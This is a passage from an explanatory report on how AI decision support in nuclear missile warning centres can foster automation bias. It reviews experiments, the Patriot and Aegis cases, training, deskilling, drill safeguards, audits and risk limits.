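A second experiment, with 316 people, confirmed that people under time pressure copied more of the AI's poor answers when they saw them before giving their own. They answered faster, with about the same overall accuracy. Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference. People who answer first may also pass up good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experts pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer.

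Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's answer first gives the better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. A warning centre has reason to choose differently, because copying a false report of an attack could do far more harm than a 17-second delay. In Blair's schedule, crews have about three minutes between receiving the satellite data and reporting their confidence, so the delay would take up about a tenth of that time. A centre should keep to whichever order it chooses. In the timed rounds of the first experiment, among people with AI help, those whose procedure kept changing scored lowest.

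The display can show where an event is and what each sensor measured, but hold back the software's verdict and confidence score. The officer will still know from the alarm that the software flagged the event. The officer chooses "missile", "not a missile" or "cannot tell yet", and the display then reveals the verdict. If the officer has not answered within 20 seconds, the display should reveal the verdict anyway, so that a busy officer does not delay the warning.

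The third option matters because advice can push people into giving an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. When they were paid for correct answers, they were more willing to admit it and asked for the AI's advice less often.

Recording a first judgement also lets a centre measure how strongly the software influences its officers. Researchers use the *weight of advice*:

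(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first puts the chance of a real launch at 20 per cent, the software's estimate is 80 and the officer settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice. In the paper's own experiment, pathologists estimated tumour cells, and the AI's figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier figures did. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

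### Yes-or-no or graded alarms

An alarm that is either on or off doesn't show how strong the evidence is. In the bell-curve example for a quiet period, an event exactly at the threshold has a 1 in 10 million chance of being an attack. The chance is about 2 per cent at two standard deviations above the threshold and about 92 per cent at three. The exact percentages depend on assumptions about rare scores that nobody has been able to check. An on-off alarm would show the same red light for all three events, but a graded alarm uses several levels to tell them apart.

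Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared the two kinds of alarm in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014). They had 44 students watch for faulty containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. All the systems flagged 68 of every 100 containers, of which about 29 were faulty. One system gave the same alarm for all 68, and the others sorted them into two or three levels. The students had no other information about the containers, so their responses at each level show roughly how many errors of each kind to expect.

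| Alarm | Flagged containers that students repaired | Needless repairs | Faults left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 of 68 | About 22 | About 13 |
| Two levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | About 10 | About 12 |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | About 9 | About 9 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found that the graded alarms greatly reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce misses. With three levels, the students ignored almost every yellow warning, although about six of the 34 containers were faulty. They may have treated yellow as "no fault", in which case a simple alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

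Grading can also make good software less useful. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had people search X-ray images of bags for weapons with software that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. At 70 and 80 per cent, the type of alarm made no significant difference. At 90 per cent, people did worse with the graded alarm (*d′* = 1.87) than with the simple one, and worse than the software would have done alone (*d′* = 2.56). Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so this is weak evidence against grading in general, but it is a reason for a centre to test its own display.

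Zhou also tried a display that hid every bag the software considered safe. People using the 70 per cent software did not want to rely on this display, but those using the 90 per cent software gave it their highest trust ratings. The 90 per cent software would still have hidden about one weapon in ten. Most of the differences in trust were not statistically significant, but they fit the concern that crews will most readily accept a filter whose mistakes are rare and hard to see.

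In both experiments, 30 per cent of the items were targets. Attacks are far rarer, so even a "high" alarm may be unlikely to be real, and the name of the level could mislead a crew. Levels work well for judging whether an event is a missile, because a centre can check how many alarms at each level came from real launches. Each level, including the lowest, should have its own minimum check, and inspectors should count how often crews carry it out.

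### Keeping raw data and disagreement visible

The crews of 1979 and 1980 caught false alarms by comparing the central display with the sensors. Showing AI users the software's verdict based on each source could give them the same chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who had experience of buying used cars. The participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable with the help of an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications.

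Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right equally often whether its two partial verdicts agreed or not. People still trusted the overall verdict more when the partial verdicts agreed.

| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verdicts agreed: people accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Partial verdicts agreed: people rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
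| Partial verdicts disagreed: people accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Partial verdicts disagreed: people rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people saw that the two partial verdicts agreed, they followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. A warning display that shows "infrared model agrees, radar model agrees" could have the same effect on a crew, even if the two models were trained on the same simulated attacks.

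This does not justify hiding sensor data from crews. The car buyers saw verdicts from the same AI, while the crews of 1979 and 1980 saw measurements that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Those crews also knew that if working satellites showed no launches, the missile count was probably wrong. The car buyers had no such rule for interpreting contradictions, and they never learned which of their answers were right.

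Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the AI's reliability. A warning centre could follow this advice for the software's verdicts while keeping each sensor's own measurements on the screen at all times. The message for a conflict should include instructions for the crew, such as "Display shows 200 missiles. Satellites show none and are working. Treat the count as unconfirmed and phone the satellite station." When the verdicts agree, the display should show whether they come from separate models and separate data.

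### Do explanations help?

Explanations often make people follow an AI more without helping them notice its mistakes. Some of the car buyers also saw written reasons for the AI's verdicts. They accepted correct advice more often than those who saw no reasons (74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent), but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice (37.7 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance). Their overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. Even the group that saw both the partial verdicts and the reasons decided correctly only 66.9 per cent of the time, when always following the AI would have made them right 75 per cent of the time.

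*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found clearer harm. When the AI was wrong, showing people its verdict, evidence and reasoning together roughly halved their odds of answering correctly, compared with no help. Showing the verdict alone, or evidence without a verdict, lowered the odds by 16 to 29 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Showing a verdict with a confidence score lowered them by 30 per cent, which was just significant. The effects of the plain verdict and the confidence score are therefore hard to distinguish, but persuasive reasoning seems to have done more harm than either.

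Other studies found little effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that when people predicted incomes or repeat offending, written analysis from a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on an AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points to a likely reason for the mixed results. In five earlier studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

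A warning display should give reasons that an officer can check in seconds. For example, an officer can check "The radar at this site has tracked the object for 40 seconds" by looking at that radar's own screen. If the reason is "The pattern is consistent with a coordinated attack", the officer can only trust the software again.

The timing of an explanation may matter too. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered 30 questions with an AI's help and rated their trust in it after each one. When their trust was above 8 out of 10, some saw reasons why the AI's next answer might be wrong. Seeing these reasons reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by 10 to 23 per cent, and helped both doctors making diagnoses and lay people answering science questions. Showing such reasons every time helped less, and in one version of the task it made people's decisions worse.

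The experiment relied on people rating their own trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer from behaviour. A warning centre could hardly ask officers for a rating during an alarm, but it could show them the strongest reason for doubt whenever the software reports an attack with high confidence, because officers are then most likely to accept its answer without checking.

### Forced pauses when minutes count

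Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. When people's trust in the AI was high, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds between seeing its answer and giving their own. These people relied less on wrong answers and made better decisions. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before its answer, did not help. The wait seems to have helped only when people already had an answer to think about.

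Forced pauses and similar methods do not always reduce over-reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why it might be wrong. But the methods that reduced over-reliance most also tended to frustrate people, and too much disruption can add to mental workload. Officers who find a pause pointless will probably learn to let it pass without using it to think.

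Whether a centre has time for a pause depends on where the pause comes. In the example of a missile with a 12-minute flight, about two minutes remained after the briefing. Ten-second pauses at five command posts in a row would use up 50 seconds of that. During an ICBM alarm, by contrast, the crew has to wait several minutes for radar anyway and can use that time to look for contradictions.

Duty officers should make the first call to each other without a pause, because the call does little harm if the alarm is false. A pause makes more sense before a crew reports high confidence in an attack, and it should include a specific question, such as "Which working sensor should have detected this by now, and has it?"

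Time pressure can make errors worse, as it did when the pathologists followed wrong AI advice. Preparing before an alarm can save more time than rushing the check. A crew that starts its shift knowing which sensors are working and which tests are due has less to find out when an alarm sounds.

### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's rules and training can matter as much as its equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a comparison of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as its main military example. Both are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. They offer a similar range of modes, from the most manual, in which operators identify every track themselves, to the most automatic, in which the system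 can fire unless a person stops it.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills and too little practice in judgement | Manuals warned of faulty equipment and stressed the sailors' own responsibility |
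| Well-known failure | Crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 | The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 |

The Army had a good reason for its default. A short-range ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide, and Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. But in 2003 many friendly aircraft were in the sky. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating rules, displays and software did not suit that mission. Operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

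Some of these errors happened while Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who concluded that such a system becomes fully automatic in practice if its staff lack proper training. A warning centre should therefore not treat a required button press as proof that somebody checked the warning.

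The crew of the Vincennes doubted Aegis, but their own expectation of an attack still misled them. They rejected the system's correct identification of the airliner and reported that it was descending when it was climbing. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. They shot the airliner down, killing nearly 300 people.

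The comparison has weaknesses. The Navy manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote as evidence of a sceptical culture dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shooting. The same manual required sailors to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it did not identify itself correctly and time was short, so a crew could distrust its equipment and still be quick to fire. Two disasters also cannot show which service made more errors overall, because the systems faced different threats in different wars.

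The cases show why a centre should decide which mistakes its default makes easy. If the software's report goes out unless an officer objects, a distracted officer will let false alarms through. If nothing goes out until an officer approves it, the same officer could delay a real warning. One compromise is to automatically send the sensor data and a report marked "unassessed", and require an officer's own judgement before anyone can raise the confidence to "high".

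Kahn (2025) shows in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that more human control is not always safer. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer controls the aircraft better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Likewise, a warning crew has no reason to recalculate a missile's path by hand. Its time is better spent gathering information the software may lack, for example by phoning a radar site.

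### Practising with AI failures

Tao's thesis experiment suggested that crews who rarely see the software fail need to practise handling failures, since a single earlier failure stopped people from following a false warning. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen wrong diagnoses in training, while the others had only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have.

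Failures can also teach people to distrust correct warnings. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Training that only lowers trust would therefore lead crews to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes but reject more of its correct assessments.

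A good exercise programme needs at least four kinds of case: a correct alarm, a false alarm, a real launch that the software misses and a quiet period in which it correctly raises no alarm. Trainers should mix them so that nobody can pass by always doubting the software. They should also vary the causes of the errors, because an officer who has practised only with impossible missile counts may not recognise a plausible false alarm. Practising with either kind of false alarm does not teach officers to look for a missed launch.

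Exercises should include time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who copied the AI's poor answers more than others early on tended to keep doing so. But when the first five-minute round had no timer, people's behaviour in that round did not predict their later behaviour. An untimed classroom test may therefore fail to identify the officers who would rely too much on the software during an alarm.

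After each exercise, officers should learn how well their confidence matched the facts. Friedman's two-minute briefing on overconfidence helped a little, and regular personal feedback might help more. If an officer rates 50 events as 90 per cent likely to be missiles and only 35 are, the officer is clearly overconfident, because a well-calibrated officer would expect about 45. Seven missiles out of ten such events would prove little, because a well-calibrated officer would get seven or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Ordinary launches and known false tracks can provide enough cases, but results from simulated attacks should stay separate.

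Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study, told Defense One that its results suggest training against automation bias could work. The study did not assign anyone to training, so a centre should test its own course by comparing officers who take it now with officers who take it a few months later.

Crews also need new training when software is updated. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing added a system called MCAS to its 737 Max to keep the aircraft stable, without properly informing pilots. Two crashes linked to the system killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. When Tesla changed its driver-assistance software in 2023, drivers received a written summary that they could ignore. A warning centre should instead require crews to practise with a new version before they use it on shift, including in situations that expose its known weaknesses.

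### Losing skills

People may also lose the ability to work without the AI. The best-known evidence is *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors search the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres began routinely using a system that highlights possible growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648.

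The doctors were experienced. Budzyń and a co-author told GI & Hepatology News that each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

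| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but their unaided work afterwards was not measurably better or worse.

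The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss of skill within the range compatible with the Polish data. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent. The studies also differed in a way that could affect their results. In Poland, doctors examined some patients without the AI after it had come into routine use, whereas each doctor in Norway had a separate final period without it and may have tried harder knowing it would not be available. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to skill loss yet.

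The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a similar example from aviation. The autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic after ice disrupted the speed measurements. The crew stalled the aircraft while the cockpit was giving them a confusing mass of alerts, and they did not recover. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the crash raised concerns about pilots who depended so much on automation that their own skills had weakened.

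Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution, though no study has established how much a warning crew needs. A crew should practice on a training console while another runs the real watch with all its tools. During practice, officers should search recorded sensor data themselves, judge unclear tracks, and put together a report from separate radar and satellite displays.

The centre can then check whether these skills are fading. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the unaided hit rate from 80 to 70 per cent, it would need about 290 test targets before the AI goes into service and another 290 afterwards. One crew could not get through that many in a day, but a centre could spread them over several months. Without the first set, it would have nothing to compare later results with.

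### Drills that cannot reach the live system

Realistic drills are useful only if nobody outside them can mistake them for an attack. In November 1979, NORAD's test data was mistaken for a real attack. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent people across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame a menu whose options were hard to tell apart. Federal investigators also found that the officer who sent the alert had mistaken a drill for a real attack, because the drill's recorded message included the words "this is not a drill".

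A centre can guard against both problems with several barriers, so that one mistake is not enough to cause an alert.

1. *Separate the computers.* Training machines can receive a copy of live sensor data through a one-way link, which is hardware that physically cannot send anything back. They should have no connection to the networks that carry real warnings.
2. *Label every simulated record.* The label should be part of the data, and the live software should reject any record that carries it. Staff can test this on an isolated copy of the live software before each drill.
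3. *Make the screens look different.* A permanent coloured border and the word "exercise" should appear on every training display. The button that ends a drill report should not resemble the one that sends a real warning.
4. *Keep a second crew on the real watch.* This crew takes no part in the drill and sees only live data, so it can still recognise a real launch.
5. *Tell everyone who might receive a stray message.* In March 1980, 72 hours' notice and an open voice line helped all the command posts recognise escaped test data at once.

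Staff who are told about a drill in advance may dismiss a real alarm. The notice should therefore give the drill's exact times and the label that the simulated data will carry. Staff should treat any alarm without that label as real until a check shows otherwise. The centre also needs a phrase that stops the drill immediately and never appears in a drill script.

Trainers can still surprise the crew, because officers who know they are in a drill need not know whether the software will be right, raise a false alarm or miss a launch. Trainers can also add the artificial targets that a centre uses to measure its hit rate to the same copied data. The crew on the training console faces an ordinary stream of events with a few targets hidden in it, and its reports cannot leave the room.

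After a training exercise, staff should compare the number of simulated records that entered the training system with the number they deleted. If any are unaccounted for, staff have to find them before anyone connects that equipment to anything else.

### Protecting an officer who doubts an alarm

An officer who doubts an alarm will sometimes be wrong, even after doing everything right. In the crisis example, an alarm had a 9 per cent chance of being real, so if officers doubt 100 such alarms, about nine will be real. A centre that punishes officers for those nine judgements will teach its crews to confirm every alarm.

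The size of the penalty for each kind of error can shift an officer's personal threshold for confirming an alarm. Suppose the centre punishes wrongly doubting a real attack 100 times as harshly as wrongly confirming a false one. An officer who thinks only about their own career then has reason to confirm any alarm with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being real, even if the centre has calculated a much stricter threshold for reporting high confidence.

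Officers can get into trouble even when they are right. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the 1983 alarm. An organisation may also trust its software over its staff for years. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how this happened in the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the system was wrong. A warning centre should therefore never treat the software's record as enough to prove that an officer made a mistake.

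The best protection is a procedure that prevents one person's doubt from stopping a warning. The officer passes the alarm on at once, marked as doubtful, with the reason and the next piece of evidence to expect. For example, the officer might report, "Satellite reports five missiles. I doubt it, because the second satellite shows nothing. Radar should detect them by minute 12." This way, the next command post loses no time if the attack is real, but still knows why the alarm may be false.

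The rules have to recognise reports that express doubt. Under STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, an officer in doubt risked a "mission failure" by staying silent and a "false report" by speaking up, with no safe way to express uncertainty. A centre should count doubtful reports separately and treat each one as acceptable, however the event turns out, if the officer sent it on time and did the required checks.

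Reviewers should judge the officer's decision before they learn whether the alarm was real, because knowing the outcome will make the right answer look obvious. They need the same screens, messages and times that the officer had, and should record what they would have done. Punishment should remain possible for falsifying a log, skipping a required check or concealing an alarm, and the centre should put that list in writing in advance.

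This protection still allows a centre to remove an officer whose judgement is poor. One wrong doubt is very little evidence of how good an officer's judgement is, but a long record can be informative. If an officer gives each of 30 events a 10 per cent chance of being a real launch, about three should be real. If 12 are, the officer doubts too much and needs more training. The same review should cover officers who confirm false alarms. Otherwise, the crew will soon learn that confirming a false alarm is safer for them than doubting a real launch.

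## Auditing a warning centre

A centre may have good written procedures for checking alarms, finding misses and protecting officers who express doubt, but its crews may not follow them on a busy night. An inspector has to find out what crews actually do. This requires the raw logs as well as the centre's own summaries, because the summaries leave out events that nobody investigated.

### What to ask for

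| Ask for | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often crews overruled the AI and were right | Counts of overruled and accepted verdicts, compared with what each event turned out to be | No overruled verdicts in a year, or "our crews trust the system" |
| Misses that sampling has uncovered | The sample size, how staff chose the tracks, the launches they found and the resulting upper limit | "We found none", with no sample size |
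| Errors that two channels share | The number of events both got wrong, and a list of everything they have in common | "Different companies built them" |
| Time to resolve false alarms | Separate times for recognising the error, formally judging it false and ending the alert, including the slowest cases | A single average |
| Near misses | Regular reports with causes and repairs, which staff compare with the computer logs | No reports |
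| Tests after each update | Every verdict that changed between the old and new versions on the same recorded events | The supplier's overall accuracy figure |

A crew can be right most of the times it overrules the AI and still miss most of the AI's errors. Suppose a crew overrules 40 of 2,000 verdicts in a year and is right 30 times. If later investigation shows that the AI made 100 errors, the crew caught 30 per cent of them. The crew also rejected ten of the 1,900 correct verdicts, or about 0.5 per cent. An inspector needs both percentages, just as an inspector assessing a detector needs both its hit rate and its false alarm rate.

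For misses, the inspector should choose which discarded tracks the staff review. Otherwise the centre could pick easy ones, even without meaning to.

An audit should compare the number of errors two systems share with the number expected by chance. If the satellite software misjudges 50 of 10,000 events and the radar software misjudges 40, we would expect them to share 50 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.2 errors by chance. Five shared errors would point to a common fault or to a kind of event that is hard for both to judge.

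A centre also has to define the times it reports. For the November 1979 alarm, Air & Space Forces Magazine gives three minutes to realise and correct the error, while other accounts give six and eight. Averages can hide the worst case. If nine alarms last one minute each and a tenth lasts 31, the average is four minutes.

A near miss is an error that someone or something caught before it did harm. A rise in near-miss reports can mean that there were more errors or that staff reported them more honestly, and comparing the reports with the computer logs helps to distinguish the two. For example, if the logs record 20 corrupted messages in a year and staff report five, they have reported 25 per cent. If staff later report 15 in a year and the logs still record 20, staff have become better at reporting and the centre is no less safe.

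An update means any change that could alter what crews see, including a retrained model, a new threshold or a new display. An update can reduce the total number of errors and still introduce errors that crews have never met before. For example, if the old version misjudges 20 of 5,000 recorded events and the new one misjudges 15, ten of those 15 may be events that the old version judged correctly. The new version should run alongside the old one before crews depend on it, and staff should be able to switch back. Between updates, a centre can set up automatic alerts for anomalies and monitor each module separately so that staff can isolate a fault. Both methods come from a report on AI in the nuclear sector that Hansen summarises for the news site MeriTalk.

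Inspectors can develop automation bias too. Stein warns that reviewers who routinely see an AI's output before forming their own judgement gradually change how they review, in ways they find hard to notice. An inspector should therefore read a sample of raw logs and write down provisional findings before opening any AI-written summary.

### The American record

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the US government for Congress, had criticised NORAD's computers before the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In 1978 it found that eight contractors were working under four Air Force offices, only one of them at NORAD. The military had also made NORAD use standard computers that were not designed to process live data continuously. These computers had so little capacity that NORAD postponed 49 missile warning requirements. According to GAO, the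 Air Force still accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before test data appeared on the live screens.

After the false alarms, a House committee chairman asked GAO what had gone wrong. GAO's report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), attributed them to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. By then NORAD had made several repairs.

| Weakness | Repair |
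|---|---|
| Staff tested software on the live warning system | A separate test facility with equivalent computers, which cost $16 million |
| A fault could change a message on its way out | Programs that trace each message and check that the output matches the input |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending to other command posts | A display of outgoing messages, and a rule that NORAD's commander releases all warnings |
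| Messages for testing the lines were blank attack warnings | Ordinary test messages with no space for a missile count |

The new test messages are the most dependable of these repairs, because they removed a hazard instead of adding a check. A faulty chip can still garble a line test, but it can no longer insert a count of attacking missiles. The rule about the commander could stop a false warning, but it also adds a step that could delay a real one.

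GAO considered the computer failures preventable but thought sensors could still produce false reports of launches, "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions". It had little time, worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters and relied on NORAD's documents and official answers. An inspector should go further and put a deliberate fault into an isolated copy of the system to see whether a new check stops it, because on 6 June 1980 a program that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat of the previous fault failed to do so.

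Four years later, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985) that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier failures but that "false events have not stopped". His public testimony gave no count of these events and did not separate sensor errors from computer errors, so it cannot show whether the repairs had failed, or whether they had worked and the remaining false events were the sensor errors that GAO had expected. To tell which, an inspector would need counts of false events by cause from before and after the repairs.

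The power supply also remained a known weakness. When commercial power failed, NORAD's warning computers could be without electricity for five or six minutes, about half the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine, before the backup started. An uninterruptible supply was due in November 1985.

NORAD's computers also processed data differently from those at the three other main command centres, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained in 1985. Such differences can help expose a false alarm, but if nobody has documented them, an officer cannot tell whether two centres disagree because of an error or because their software differs.

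The replacement of the computers was repeatedly delayed. In 1982 the Defense Department promised it by 1987, but by 1985 the expected date was 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation. The Air Force had planned to spend more than $775 million on them through 1989 and expected to need at least another $535 million and five more years.

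In 1982 a House committee also asked for progress reports every three months. The department objected that this was "a little much for us to do", and Bowsher found no evidence that it was sending any. Each audit finding should therefore have a named person responsible for the repair, a deadline and a test of whether the repair works. The next inspector should start with the overdue repairs.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

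An audit of one centre can miss faults that arise between organisations, for example when an intelligence agency's AI influences how a warning crew reads an alarm. A fail-safe review covers the wider system. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They aim to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

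Williams argues that such reviews now have to cover AI, including AI outside the command system. Governments already use it in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning. Most of the technology comes from commercial firms whose engineers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that testing can validate them, but Williams thinks both assumptions may no longer hold.

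The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for these reviews, and the article does not identify a warning system in which AI has caused an error. Its argument is based on how AI differs from older technology, which is a good reason to conduct reviews but does not indicate how many faults they would find.

If reviewers visit every five years and the centre updates its model every three months, the crew will use about 20 versions between visits. A large update should therefore trigger an extra, smaller review. Reviewers need security clearances, access to the raw logs and someone who understands machine learning. They need to be independent of the people who built, bought or run the system.

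### Is a human in the loop enough?

Governments usually promise safety by keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, that this is not enough. An AI's error can spread through a complex system before it reaches anyone who could recognise it. The person may also trust the AI too much, or distrust it and hesitate when speed matters. In their view, the promise creates a false sense of security because it does not guarantee a low risk of accidental launch.

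They propose judging the whole system by its results, as American regulators do with nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates the idea with skydiving. A regulator can require that a parachute open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it. In 1986 the commission set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

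Saltini and Pan do suggest a comparable number for nuclear weapons. Countries could agree, for instance, to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year, though Saltini and Pan do not derive this figure. They also want countries to agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, whether or not humans are in the loop.

To estimate the risk, engineers would draw an *event tree*, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that could stop it. Suppose an AI produces one serious false warning a year. Other software fails to correct 1 in 100 of these, the crew accepts 1 in 100 of the rest, and senior officers accept 1 in 100 of what reaches them. If the president then orders a launch one time in ten, the risk is

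1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 10 million per year

Those figures are invented, but they show what the method requires. The limit applies to all faults together, so if a system reached it through this fault alone, any other fault would put it over the limit.

The human-in-the-loop rule still has advantages. An inspector can observe whether a person approves each warning, and people did stop the known false alarms. Saltini and Pan would keep several layers of safeguards, as reactor regulators do, but they object to treating a person's presence as proof of safety.

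### Can anyone verify a limit that low?

By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would take 30 million years without an accidental launch to show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per year. The roughly 65 years of missile warning without one show only that the risk is probably below about 5 per cent per year.

Counting cannot confirm the reactor benchmark either. If 400 reactors ran for 50 years without a large release, that would put the rate below about 1 in 6,700 per year of operation, a limit still far above one in a million. Regulators rely on event trees as well, but reactor engineers can supply data for them by testing pumps and valves thousands of times. A warning centre can likewise test its communications lines, its sensors and its software's performance on ordinary launches, but it cannot measure how often a president would order a launch after a convincing false warning.

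The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the AI's false warnings is convincing enough to get past the other software, the crew and the senior officers. That adds 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 per year, which is a thousand times the limit. This shared cause stays within the limit only if fewer than one serious false warning in a million defeats all three safeguards. Showing that by experiment would take about three million realistic trials without a failure.

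Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They write that event trees handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that countries may find they cannot confidently quantify the risk. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. But a government could choose optimistic figures and announce that it had met the limit, and other countries could not check the claim without access to some of that government's most secret systems.

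An event tree is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. In the example, the shared cause accounts for almost all the risk. Halving the risk from that cause would therefore roughly halve the total, while making each safeguard ten times better against ordinary errors would barely reduce it. That conclusion holds even if the estimate of how the president would act is badly wrong.

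A centre can also set limits on things it can count. To show that a crew accepts fewer than 1 in 100 false warnings in drills, the centre would need about 300 drills without a failure. If it allows one threat assessment conference from an internal fault every five years, 15 years without one would be fairly strong evidence that it is meeting the limit. A centre could learn within months that it was exceeding one of these limits, though showing that it was meeting one would take much longer.

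### What the current rules require

Most of the rules that governments have adopted concern the decision to launch, and they ask little of warning systems.

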